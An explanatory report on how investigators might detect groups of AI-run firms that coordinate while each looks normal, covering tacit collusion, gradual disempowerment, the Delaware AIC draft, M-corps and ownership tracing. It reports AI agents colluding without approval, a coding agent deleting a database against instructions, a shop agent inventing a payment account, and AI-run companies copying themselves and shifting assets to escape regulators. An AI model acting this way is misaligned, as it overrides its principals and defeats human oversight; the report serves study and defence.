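# Detecting coordinated AI-run firms that each look normal

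## What would have to be detected

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, selling or sending messages, with little human input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents as working in a loop: a language model plans how to make progress, acts through its software tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Organisations already use agents to process documents and answer customers. An AI-run firm is a legally registered business, regardless of who owns it, in which agents also make the everyday decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge and whom to pay.

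On paper, an AI-run firm can look like any other, with a registration number, filed accounts and tax payments. The concern is that many such firms, each unremarkable, could together pursue something that no person chose or can stop. Nobody has publicly documented such a group. The nearest known case involved AI agents rather than firms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers OpenAI agents that coordinated with one another without approval in the summer of 2026. Most knowledge about detection comes from human crime and cartels, where investigators could question people and someone had usually broken a law.

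### Fifty small suppliers

Suppose fifty small companies sell cables, phone cases and kitchen hardware through online marketplaces. Each has a registered owner and one AI agent, which orders the stock, sets the prices and answers customers. An auditor visits one of the companies and finds that the invoices match the deliveries, the bank balance reconciles, the tax return is right, and the owner exists and signed the accounts. The company passes the audit, and so do the other forty-nine.

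Comparing the fifty sets of books shows that, over eighteen months, the companies have moved nearly all their purchases to the same three warehouses. They give each other generous trade credit. None enters a product line where another of the fifty already sells, and when an outside rival appears, two or three of them cut prices until it leaves. They spend much of their surplus on rented computing capacity, in contracts small enough to pass as running costs. When one owner closes a company, its orders move to the others within a week.

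The auditors were right that each company's accounts give a fair picture of that company, which is what they had to check. The relations between the companies are the troubling part, and nobody had the job of examining them. Nor can anyone tell from the books alone whether the companies broke the law. They divided a market, which is typically illegal, if they agreed to stay out of each other's product lines, but they did nothing unusual if each one simply avoided crowded markets.

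### What it means to control a firm

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of AI "loss of control" from legislation, expert statements and research papers and found no consensus. The two definitions with the broadest backing differ on whether people must also have no clear way to regain control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, requires only that humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, backed by over thirty countries, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control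 under the first definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the second, because people easily regained control.

Both definitions concern AI systems, and a firm needs a slightly different one. An owner might be able to shut down a model but have no idea what the company has been buying. Effective human control of a firm means that an identifiable person can learn what the firm is doing, change it and stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it depends on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An owner who cannot follow what the agent is doing has lost the sensing part of that loop, even if they can still shut the agent down.

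Chin and colleagues also insist that control always belongs to someone, whether an individual, an organised group or humanity as a whole, and that losing it at one level need not mean losing it at another. Each owner among the fifty suppliers can close a company, but none can stop all fifty, so whether anyone has "lost control" depends on whether you ask about a single company or the whole group.

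### Three explanations for the same pattern

The side-by-side books could have quite different explanations. One is that the fifty agents message each other or take orders from a common source. That would be coordination, in which firms adjust their conduct to one another toward a joint result through communication, common direction or learned mutual response.

The last item on that list causes most of the difficulty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves secret meetings and written agreements, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves without communicating. Software can collude tacitly. The paper cites a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which independent pricing programs competed in a standard model of a market with few sellers. The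 programs systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they exchanged no messages and nobody had programmed them to collude. So an investigator who searches the fifty companies' communications and finds nothing has ruled out only explicit collusion.

In another story, the firms don't coordinate. Fifty owners who have never met all rent the same AI model and give it much the same instructions. Every copy rates the same three warehouses as the cheapest and a crowded product line as unprofitable. Economists call similar behaviour by several firms parallel conduct, whatever its cause. The cause here is called algorithmic monoculture, which means that many firms rely on the same or similar models and so behave alike without any contact. Similar behaviour doesn't require a plan. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports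 an experiment in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and converged, though nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for it.

In principle, investigators could distinguish coordination from the effects of a shared model by replacing the agent in company seventeen with a human buyer who has different habits. If the other forty-nine companies are coordinating, they should act to protect the joint result, perhaps by undercutting the newcomer or cutting off its credit. Companies that merely share a model should react only as any competitor would. In practice, investigators can rarely run this experiment, and the results would be hard to interpret because honest firms also watch their rivals closely. Idowu and colleagues list the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation among their open problems.

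### Gradual disempowerment

The remaining story, gradual disempowerment, requires neither contact nor a shared model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

Their argument starts with why these systems serve people tolerably well at present. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and pay for work around 60%, so most economic activity relies on people as both buyers and workers. If AI removes the need for human work, that dependence ends, and people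 also lose much of their ability to steer these systems, because most consumers' influence came from their wages.

This outcome can occur without any AI system aiming for it. A company that keeps strict human oversight is slower than a rival that lets its agents decide, so it either follows the rival or shrinks. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of that money lobbying for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues state that the risk exists "without any coordinated power-seeking", and that the drift can continue while each AI system successfully follows its own local goals.

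People might not notice the change in who decides, either. In the milder version of the scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy and the economy grows fast, and that growth masks the change. Similarly, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows rapidly while human control declines, and in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) people can keep formal authority after they lose effective influence.

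This argument is about incentives, and nobody has observed the end state. The American figures describe an economy in which the change has not happened, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Even if the full scenario is unlikely, it shows a problem for detection. Suppose the fifty suppliers exchange no messages and their agents come from different makers. Every owner could inspect, change or stop the company at any time, but none does, because the agents decide better and interfering costs money. A perfect test for coordination would correctly find none, and a check on whether each owner has effective control would find nothing wrong, even though human influence over that trade had shrunk.

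Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a related contrast between sudden and gradual loss of control. The sudden kind involves a single very capable agent. The gradual kind is unintentional and involves many agents, with causes that feed back on each other. Chin's precedent for the gradual kind is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and rebounded in under half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order in stock-index futures and to the selling by high-speed trading programs that followed. Nobody planned the crash, and the shift to automated trading behind it had taken years. However, the crash was easier to detect than gradual drift may be, because it was obvious within minutes, while a slow transfer of decisions to agents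 may never produce such a visible event.

Much of the literature on loss of control would also miss this scenario. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain and rated the remaining scenarios by economic damage. Firms that make money and pay their taxes would rate very low on that scale.

### Three facts, three kinds of evidence

"AI agents run this firm", "this firm coordinates with others" and "no human controls this firm" are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the others. If one person secretly owned all fifty suppliers and told the agents to keep out of each other's way, the firms would be AI-run and coordinated, but they would entirely obey their owner. An investigator who uncovered this would have found a hidden conglomerate under human control. Conversely, a single company whose owner can no longer alter what its agent does is outside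 human control, even if it doesn't coordinate with any other firm. The Commission's code also separates coordination from loss of control. It lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies of a model that can give rise to risk, and loss of control among the risks themselves.

Agents' logs, the payroll, and perhaps the hours and speed at which a company replies can provide evidence that AI runs it. Detecting coordination requires comparing firms. Loss of control is harder to detect than either, because control that nobody exercises leaves few traces. An owner who never overrules the agent may be satisfied or powerless, and the accounts look the same in both cases. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses AI-run companies with human owners, raises the possibility that the AI's private goal diverges from the owner's. The company's records would show no difference until the two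 goals called for different actions. The most direct evidence would be whether an attempt to change or stop the firm succeeds.

### Where evidence can appear

Evidence can turn up at four levels.

- One firm: its accounts, its registered owner, the records its agents leave. This level can reveal AI operation and sometimes a loss of control. A message log might hint at coordination, but the other party's conduct is missing.
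- A link between two firms: a payment, a shared director or address, a message from one agent to another, a price that moves whenever another price does.
- A network of firms: here the fifty suppliers' common warehouses and circular credit become visible. Investigators often draw a transaction network, with accounts or firms as points and the payments between them as links.
- The whole economy: for instance the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Gradual disempowerment would show here if it showed anywhere, though a national total cannot point to a particular firm.

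Different institutions work at each level. An auditor sees one company's books, a bank sees its own customers' payments, and a statistical office sees survey returns and totals. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can emerge "that no single organisation's controls can reach", and that on the open internet failures appear across whole populations of agents. Their warning is about the companies that deploy agents, but it seems likely to apply also to the authorities that supervise those companies.

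### How good a test would have to be

A test at any of these levels will make errors, and how much they matter depends first on the base rate, the share of all firms that belong to the group being sought. Recall is the share of true cases that the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. When the base rate is very low, a test that flags nearly every guilty firm can still have low precision, because innocent firms are so numerous that those flagged by mistake can outnumber the guilty ones.

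A signal's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. If most honest suppliers use the same AI model, the fact that all fifty suppliers use it has a ratio close to one and is very weak evidence. Suppose, though, that company twelve started selling cables on the day company thirty-one stopped, and that this happened with eleven products in a row. Chance and a shared model explain that much less well, so the ratio is much higher.

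Researchers can calibrate these numbers for human cartels using past cases, although those cases are a skewed sample. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. According to Idowu and colleagues, one member, MAN, escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel to the authorities. There are no confirmed cases of coordinated groups of AI-run firms, so nobody can measure recall, and the base rate may be zero. Anyone who quotes a recall figure for them is taking it from human cases and assuming that colluding software leaves the same traces as colluding people.

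## Whether a firm can operate without human control today

No AI system is a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a corporation is one, but that responsibility for its actions still leads back to identifiable humans. When Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for giving a customer wrong advice, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline.

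An AI can run a company without being a person if the rules for that type of company let software make the decisions. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its owners, called members, can use a private contract, called the operating agreement, to set who makes which decisions.

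### Putting an algorithm in charge of an LLC

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility already allows a company with no human in it. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his steps. One person forms an LLC as its only member. An operating agreement commits the company to act as an autonomous system determines. The person then withdraws, leaving a company with no members that must still follow the software. The company can own property, sign contracts and hire lawyers, and in practice the software exercises those rights. Bayern's example was a program that runs a Bitcoin vending machine business.

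The withdrawal is the weak point because many American LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer also doubted that courts would read the statutes in a way that leaves a company to software. Bayern replied in a 2019 essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, that such objections rest on policy views about the outcome and don't refute his reading of the statutes. Two LLCs may also be able to avoid dissolution by owning each other, so that each has a member without needing a human.

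The dispute matters less for detection than it might seem, because a firm can have a member and still lack effective human control. An ordinary LLC with an inattentive owner does not rely on an untested legal theory, and it looks like any other LLC in the register.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, took Bayern's argument as given and asked why anyone would launch such a company. The motives that Yampolskiy quotes from LoPucki include terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and avoiding liability, which is the closest to ordinary business. A founder gives the algorithm a general goal, such as maximising financial return, then gives up control at launch and leaves the algorithm to work out how to achieve it.

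LoPucki expected these entities to be hard to deter because they have no human controller to imprison or shame. He also expected them to be easy to copy. In some jurisdictions, forming a company takes an hour and costs seventy dollars. If copies exist in three jurisdictions, a court that revokes one charter does not affect the other two.

AI-run firms might not spread so easily. A founder who really gives up control also gives up any secure claim to the profits, while one who keeps a claim leaves a payment trail and has a motive to keep interfering. Seventy dollars buys a shell company, but turning it into a working business costs more. Each copy needs a bank account, suppliers and some standing with customers, and banks ask who is behind a company before they open an account.

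*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) raises a different objection, that governments can dissolve the corporations they create, so the off-switch problem "is already solved" for AI-run corporations. That seems right for a single company the authorities have identified. It doesn't answer LoPucki's point about copies, because a government can dissolve only companies under its jurisdiction and must first know that they belong together.

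### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may soon offer a legal form designed for firms that operate without human control. The state has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, so its company law matters well beyond its borders. Delaware News reported that a 2025 resolution directed the state's AI Commission to draft legislation for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with exemptions from some rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) said a subcommittee was working on the draft, with ideas from a group that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez had formed.

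The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and could sue and be sued in its own name.

The draft requires an AIC's manager to be an AI agent, defined as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the company loses its agent, the human side must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 days, so a human who took over permanently would risk having the company dissolved.

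Each AIC has one member, either a person or a Delaware company. During the sandbox the member has to be a company, with a named individual as the contact for the state. The member puts in the starting capital and must add more whenever the AIC's capital falls below a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, a duty that creditors can enforce. The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care.

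The member's powers cover all three parts of effective human control. The member can learn what the firm is doing, because the agent must document every action in a signed record and the member can read any record. The member can also change the agent's structure, abilities and training, and can dissolve the company at will. A sandbox applicant must also swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent.

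But most of these are powers that the member may leave unused, and the draft doesn't require anyone to review the agent's decisions regularly. A member who reads nothing is generally not liable for the company's debts while the AIC has enough capital. The main exceptions are using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, and allowing business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The "should have known" test gives members some reason to check what the company is doing. The only person the draft expects to be present during normal business hours works for the registered agent, the local firm that receives the AIC's legal papers.

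The draft would also prevent AICs from using Bayern's route. An AIC without a member would dissolve, the operating agreement couldn't override that rule, and one AIC couldn't be the member of another. The draft doesn't expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that then becomes the member of a second AIC, though in the sandbox a committee would have to approve that LLC as an applicant.

### What the sandbox would let regulators see

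The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. It would normally decide on an application within 30 days. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole sandbox could last up to 30. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, could demand records, suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion of lawbreaking or harm to the state's interests.

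The draft allows an AIC in the sandbox to trade only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC supply shops but not sell a phone case to a person.

The labelling is the most useful part for detection. Every AIC must carry "AIC" or the full phrase in its name. Its founding certificate names the member and states that an AI agent manages the business, and the contents go on public record. A sandbox AIC must also disclose its status and registration number before dealing with anyone. If the fifty suppliers from the earlier example were AICs, an investigator could at least list them as AI-run firms, which nobody can now do for ordinary LLCs.

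The public could learn little beyond that. The records that participants submit to the sandbox authorities would be exempt from disclosure under Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) singles out this exemption as raising questions about accountability. The authorities could share the records with other state agencies, federal agencies and some foreign regulators, and could publish general results, but outside researchers couldn't compare one AIC's reports with another's. This is in tension with commission member Patrick Callahan's promise, reported by Government Technology, that agents would be tested with "regulators, and the public, involved from the start".

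Regulators could make that comparison, since they would hold all the files, but the draft includes no instruction to do so. Each application, report and audit covers one participant, and the listed grounds for suspension concern a single participant's conduct. A committee that wanted to look for coordination would probably have the authority to write rules for it.

### The dispute over the bill

Supporters told Spotlight Delaware that the sandbox would let the state test how autonomous businesses operate. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, argued publicly for the plan and announced it on 14 July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, objected that one of the two would run the sandbox and the other has a company building in this field. Stan also mentions that Nay co-wrote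 a 2023 article in *Science*, which found no clear bar to AI-run companies in the existing law of several states. If that finding is correct, people can already run such companies, and the AIC would mostly add a label, a capital requirement, supervision and a more explicit liability shield.

Critics have focused on that shield. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, says it seems too generous and lacks a developed justification. Delaware also has money at stake. Corporate taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would owe $1,000 a year in tax.

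On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents on the plan. According to TechSpot, Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn reported that, as of 19 November, the bill was still a draft, not yet introduced in the General Assembly. TechSpot, citing Spotlight Delaware, reported that it would likely be introduced in 2027.

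In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a similar category, corporations operated by AI agents, in a *Financial Times* opinion piece. The essay *A Company That Was Nobody* recounts the exchange that followed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that this would give machines general access to financial, economic and political systems. Milei replied by quoting Harari's own book, to the effect that people have always organised collective work through fictions.

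### A responsible human or a traceable owner

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, think such companies would be dangerous. Their December 2026 paper calls them machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the paper's central scenario, which extends LoPucki's replication argument to copies that work together. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits companies governed by blockchain software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator goes after one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

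Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one person, identifiable to the authorities, who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, and stricter anti-money-laundering standards that could cut M-corps off from banks. Existing state bans on AI personhood wouldn't help, because an M-corp is legally an ordinary company run by software.

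AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so after an accident it may be unclear which one caused it, or on whose behalf. To address this, *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run but identifiable humans would own. The law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so that the act could be traced to the owners.

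They also expect the A-corp form to make agents more predictable. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and in their scheme the A-corp holds both. An agent managing an A-corp would therefore share control only with agents it trusted to have the same goals, and A-corps whose agents chose badly would run out of money. Those that survived would act like coherent agents with assets to lose, so fines would influence them even if no AI inside cared about the law.

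The two sides disagree most sharply over whether a fine is enough. If an AI-run firm can gain an amount *g* by breaking a rule, and the authorities will catch and fine it with probability *p*, a fine *F* deters the firm when *pF* is greater than *g*. For a gain of $30,000 and a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $300,000. However, limited liability means that the authorities can usually collect no more than the firm owns, so no fine would deter this firm if it owned only $100,000.

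Hoel and Aguirre's M-corps limit what a fine can reach by moving assets to sister companies. A human manager also has to consider prison, however little money the company has. Defenders of the A-corp could reply that moving assets requires the certificate, so investigators would have a record of the transfer and the names of the owners on both sides. They could also propose requiring more capital, as Delaware's draft does. Both answers work only where the rules apply, and *How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary adoption won't be enough.

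Sources also disagree about evidence of intent. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended, and Hoel and Aguirre point out that an M-corp's intentions might be recorded in reasoning logs of millions or billions of documents. The Delaware draft simply presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. California's AB 316 has addressed a related problem since January 2026 by barring people who build or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own.

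Each proposal also relies on a human who may not control the firm. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. An A-corp's owner could be a front in the same way. Even a genuine owner need not be in control, because Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would hold owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have averted. The A-corp is useful for finding the owner, but it leaves open whether the owner could have stopped the firm.

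This is why A-corps do little against gradual disempowerment, which *How to Count AIs* lists among the objections to its own proposal. In an economy of A-corps, AI managers could make nearly all the decisions even if every transaction led back to a human owner. The profits could still give people influence as owners and buyers, but most people's economic influence comes from wages, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Dividends would replace those wages only if ownership were very widely spread. The concern is greater if the proposal's own selection argument is right, because the surviving A-corps would then pursue the goals of their AI managers.

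Requiring every company to have a responsible human with real control addresses the problem more directly. Competition would still push against the rule, and a country that insisted on it might lose business to one that didn't. Defenders of AI-run companies also make an argument about the AI's incentives. According to Markovic, Salib and Goldstein have argued elsewhere that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer.

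Applying either rule to the fifty suppliers would produce the names of fifty real people. Those names would help an investigator who suspected one person of owning the whole group, but they wouldn't by themselves reveal that the agents of fifty separate owners were dividing a market.

### What agents have managed in practice

Whether agents are competent to run a firm is a separate question from whether the law lets them. The best-known test is Project Vend, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In spring 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a payment tablet. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices, managed stock and answered customers.

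By Anthropic's account, published that June, the business's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and stood in for the wholesalers. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, some of whom enjoyed talking the agent into discounts.

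In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better software tools and added an agent as chief executive and shops in New York and London. The business mostly stopped losing money. People still did the physical work and intervened when the agents made bad decisions. For example, the agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

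Simulations remove the physical work and allow repeated trials. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for a single human player. Every model also had runs that collapsed, often because the model misread a delivery date and never recovered. For an unsupervised firm, these collapses matter more than the average result, because no one would be there to restart it.

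These results are old for this field, so the 2025 losses are weak evidence of what current models can do. A more recent trial is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. Quinn reports that an agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, writes a monthly update for the shop's blog and hires the employees. In Project Vend, by contrast, the organisers supplied the labour. Andon Market therefore comes close to an AI-run firm in its everyday decisions, although a single experimental shop can't show how reliably agents would run many ordinary ones.

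The fifty suppliers would be easier to run than a physical shop. They sell online and could use other companies' warehouses, so most of the work is ordering, pricing and correspondence, which agents in these trials already did. The trials provide much less evidence about whether agents can run a firm for months without people stepping in to fix problems, or handle customers and suppliers who try to cheat them.

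These cases also include no firm outside human control. In Project Vend, the organisers could read what the agent wrote, change its instructions and close the shop, and they changed the set-up considerably between the two phases. They had built the project to study the agent, so they watched it far more closely than a busy owner would.

In larger companies, human control may weaken one function at a time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading AI developers are delegating research and development to agents inside the company. At first the agents assist staff. As they become more numerous and capable, the tasks people still do become bottlenecks, and competition pushes the company to delegate those too, eventually including safety assessments and decisions about releasing a model. This process is under way but incomplete, and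 the paper's end point, with no human left in the loop, is a forecast. A company partway through it would still have human directors, a payroll and audited accounts, and wouldn't appear in a register of AI-run companies such as Delaware's.

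## Tracing who owns and controls a company

An investigator who suspects that fifty companies are really one will usually start with ownership, because governments already collect the records. The investigator looks for each company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns, controls or profits from it. Methods for tracing ownership were developed largely to expose shell companies, which are registered but do little or no business of their own, and which people often use to hold assets or hide an owner. The fifty suppliers buy and sell real goods, so they aren't shells, but the same methods could show whether one person secretly owns them all.

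### Deciding which records match

The UK register is a good example of the method because anyone can search it online. Since 2016 it has listed "people with significant control" (PSCs). Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that a PSC may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, be able to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions in some other way.

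Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, analysed a June 2024 copy of these records. Removing dissolved and inactive companies cut the number of entities by 32%, and removing ownership links that had ended cut the number of links by 11%. They also had to decide which records referred to the same person or firm. Companies are fairly easy to match because they have registration numbers, but people are harder because they move house, change their names and fill in forms carelessly. Knobel (2021), in *Beneficial Ownership Verification*, mentions 500 ways of writing "British" in unverified records.

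If an analyst fails to link records of the same person, one owner of fifty companies can look like fifty separate owners. Linking records of different people by mistake can make strangers look like one person who owns suspiciously many companies. Even a name with a month and year of birth may not identify one person. If the 5.2 million individual owners on the UK register were born evenly over fifty years, about 8,700 would share any given month and year of birth, so a common name could still match several of them. Passport or ID numbers, which Latvia's register includes, settle most such cases.

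Jofre and Knobel merged records using company numbers for firms and automatically generated identifiers for people. This reduced the number of entity records by 10% and person records by 5%, but these percentages don't measure how many of the merges were correct.

### Linking companies to each other

After removing duplicates, analysts can link companies that share a director, an address, a formation date or a formation agent (a business that sets up companies for clients). *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry* (2021) used this network approach on Dutch companies to look for businesses that illegally form and manage companies for others. In one of its worked examples, 100 companies share one office address, often with no owner on record. Coders then looked up the directors by hand, for instance on LinkedIn, and could mark an answer as unknown.

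The manual step matters because shared details often have an innocent explanation. An accountant may let a hundred clients use the office address, and a cheap formation agent may register dozens of unrelated companies in a week. If the fifty suppliers had all used that agent, their shared address would have a likelihood ratio close to one.

Shared owners are stronger evidence. Jofre and Knobel found that 88% of individual owners on the UK register are linked to just one entity, so somebody with fifty stands out. The most extreme case was a person with 1,296, whom earlier investigations had connected to a formation agent that sold shelf companies, which are registered in advance and left dormant until sold. Jofre and Knobel think that people with more than 20 or 100 entities are probably senior managers or nominees, who hold a position or shares on someone else's behalf. Counting entities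 per owner would therefore catch someone who carelessly registered as the owner of all fifty suppliers, but not someone who recruited a different nominee for each, because each nominee would be linked to just one entity, like most owners on the register.

### Following ownership upward

Analysts next follow each chain of shareholdings until it reaches a human. Suppose Maria owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of company C. Maria's economic share of C is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. She still controls C, because her majority decides how B votes and B's majority decides what C does.

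The gap between an owner's economic share and their control widens with each layer of ownership. An owner with 51% at each of three levels has an economic share of about 13% but still controls the company at the bottom. Under earlier EU rules, somebody asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether to multiply the shares and compare the result with the 25% threshold, or to examine the chain of control.

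The EU's 2024 regulation uses both tests. Its *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more, and calculates indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results. *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) traces control level by level, and sets the threshold for control through ownership at 50% plus one share. *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024) covers chains that combine the two. If Maria owned 60% of B and B owned 30% of C, multiplication would give her only 18% of C, but she would still be a beneficial owner of C because she controls B, whose stake is above 25%.

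Ownership thresholds give people an incentive to keep their stakes below them. If five friends own 20% each, no one reaches 25%. Knobel, who leads beneficial ownership research at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues that companies claiming to have no beneficial owner for this reason deserve a thorough investigation. Article 52 allows the European Commission to lower the threshold for high-risk types of company, normally to 15% or less.

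Tracing control through a large network requires a different procedure from tracing ownership. The investigator starts with one person and adds every company in which that person has a majority of the votes. The investigator then counts those companies' votes as the person's own, which may produce new majorities elsewhere, and repeats this until there are no more companies to add.

### Companies that own each other

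For economic shares, a matrix does the work. Let *A* be a table of the companies' direct holdings in each other, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the fraction of company *j* that company *i* owns. Let *D* be a similar table of people's direct holdings, with a row for each person and a column for each company. Then *DA* gives the shares that people hold through one intermediate company, *DA*² the shares they hold through two, and so on. The total shares, *T*, are the sum:

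*T* = *D* + *DA* + *DA*² + … = *D*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last step is the matrix version of the formula 1 + *a* + *a*² + … = 1/(1 − *a*), which holds for a positive *a* below 1. For Maria, the matrix formula gives 60% of B and 36% of C, as before.

The inverse of (*I* − *A*) adds up ownership along every route from a person to a company, including routes that loop. Suppose companies B and C each own half of the other, and John owns the remaining half of each. John's total share of either company, *x*, is his direct half plus half of his total share in the other company. So *x* = 0.5 + 0.5*x*, which gives *x* = 1, and John owns 100% of both companies. He would still own 100% of both if he directly held just 1% of each and the companies held 99% of each other.

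If the companies own 100% of each other, the calculation has no unique solution. John has no direct share, so the equation becomes *x* = *x*, which any number satisfies. In matrix terms, *I* − *A* now has ones on the diagonal and minus ones elsewhere, so its determinant is (1 × 1) − (−1 × −1) = 0. The matrix is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse. *D* contains only zeros for these companies, so there is no human at the top of the ownership chain. The same thing happens in a larger group whose members together hold all of one another's shares.

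Software can find such loops easily, but a loop is poor evidence that AI runs the firm, because a human may still be in charge. The Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), also by Knobel, describes how a man called John could build one. He forms company A, which forms and owns company B, and then he transfers his shares in A to B. John no longer appears in the ownership chain, but he still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. In his 2021 presentation, Knobel mentioned more than 400 circular structures. They predate AI agents capable of running a firm, so people must have set them up. A loop is still a good reason to ask who operates the bank account.

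### How often tracing finds the right owner

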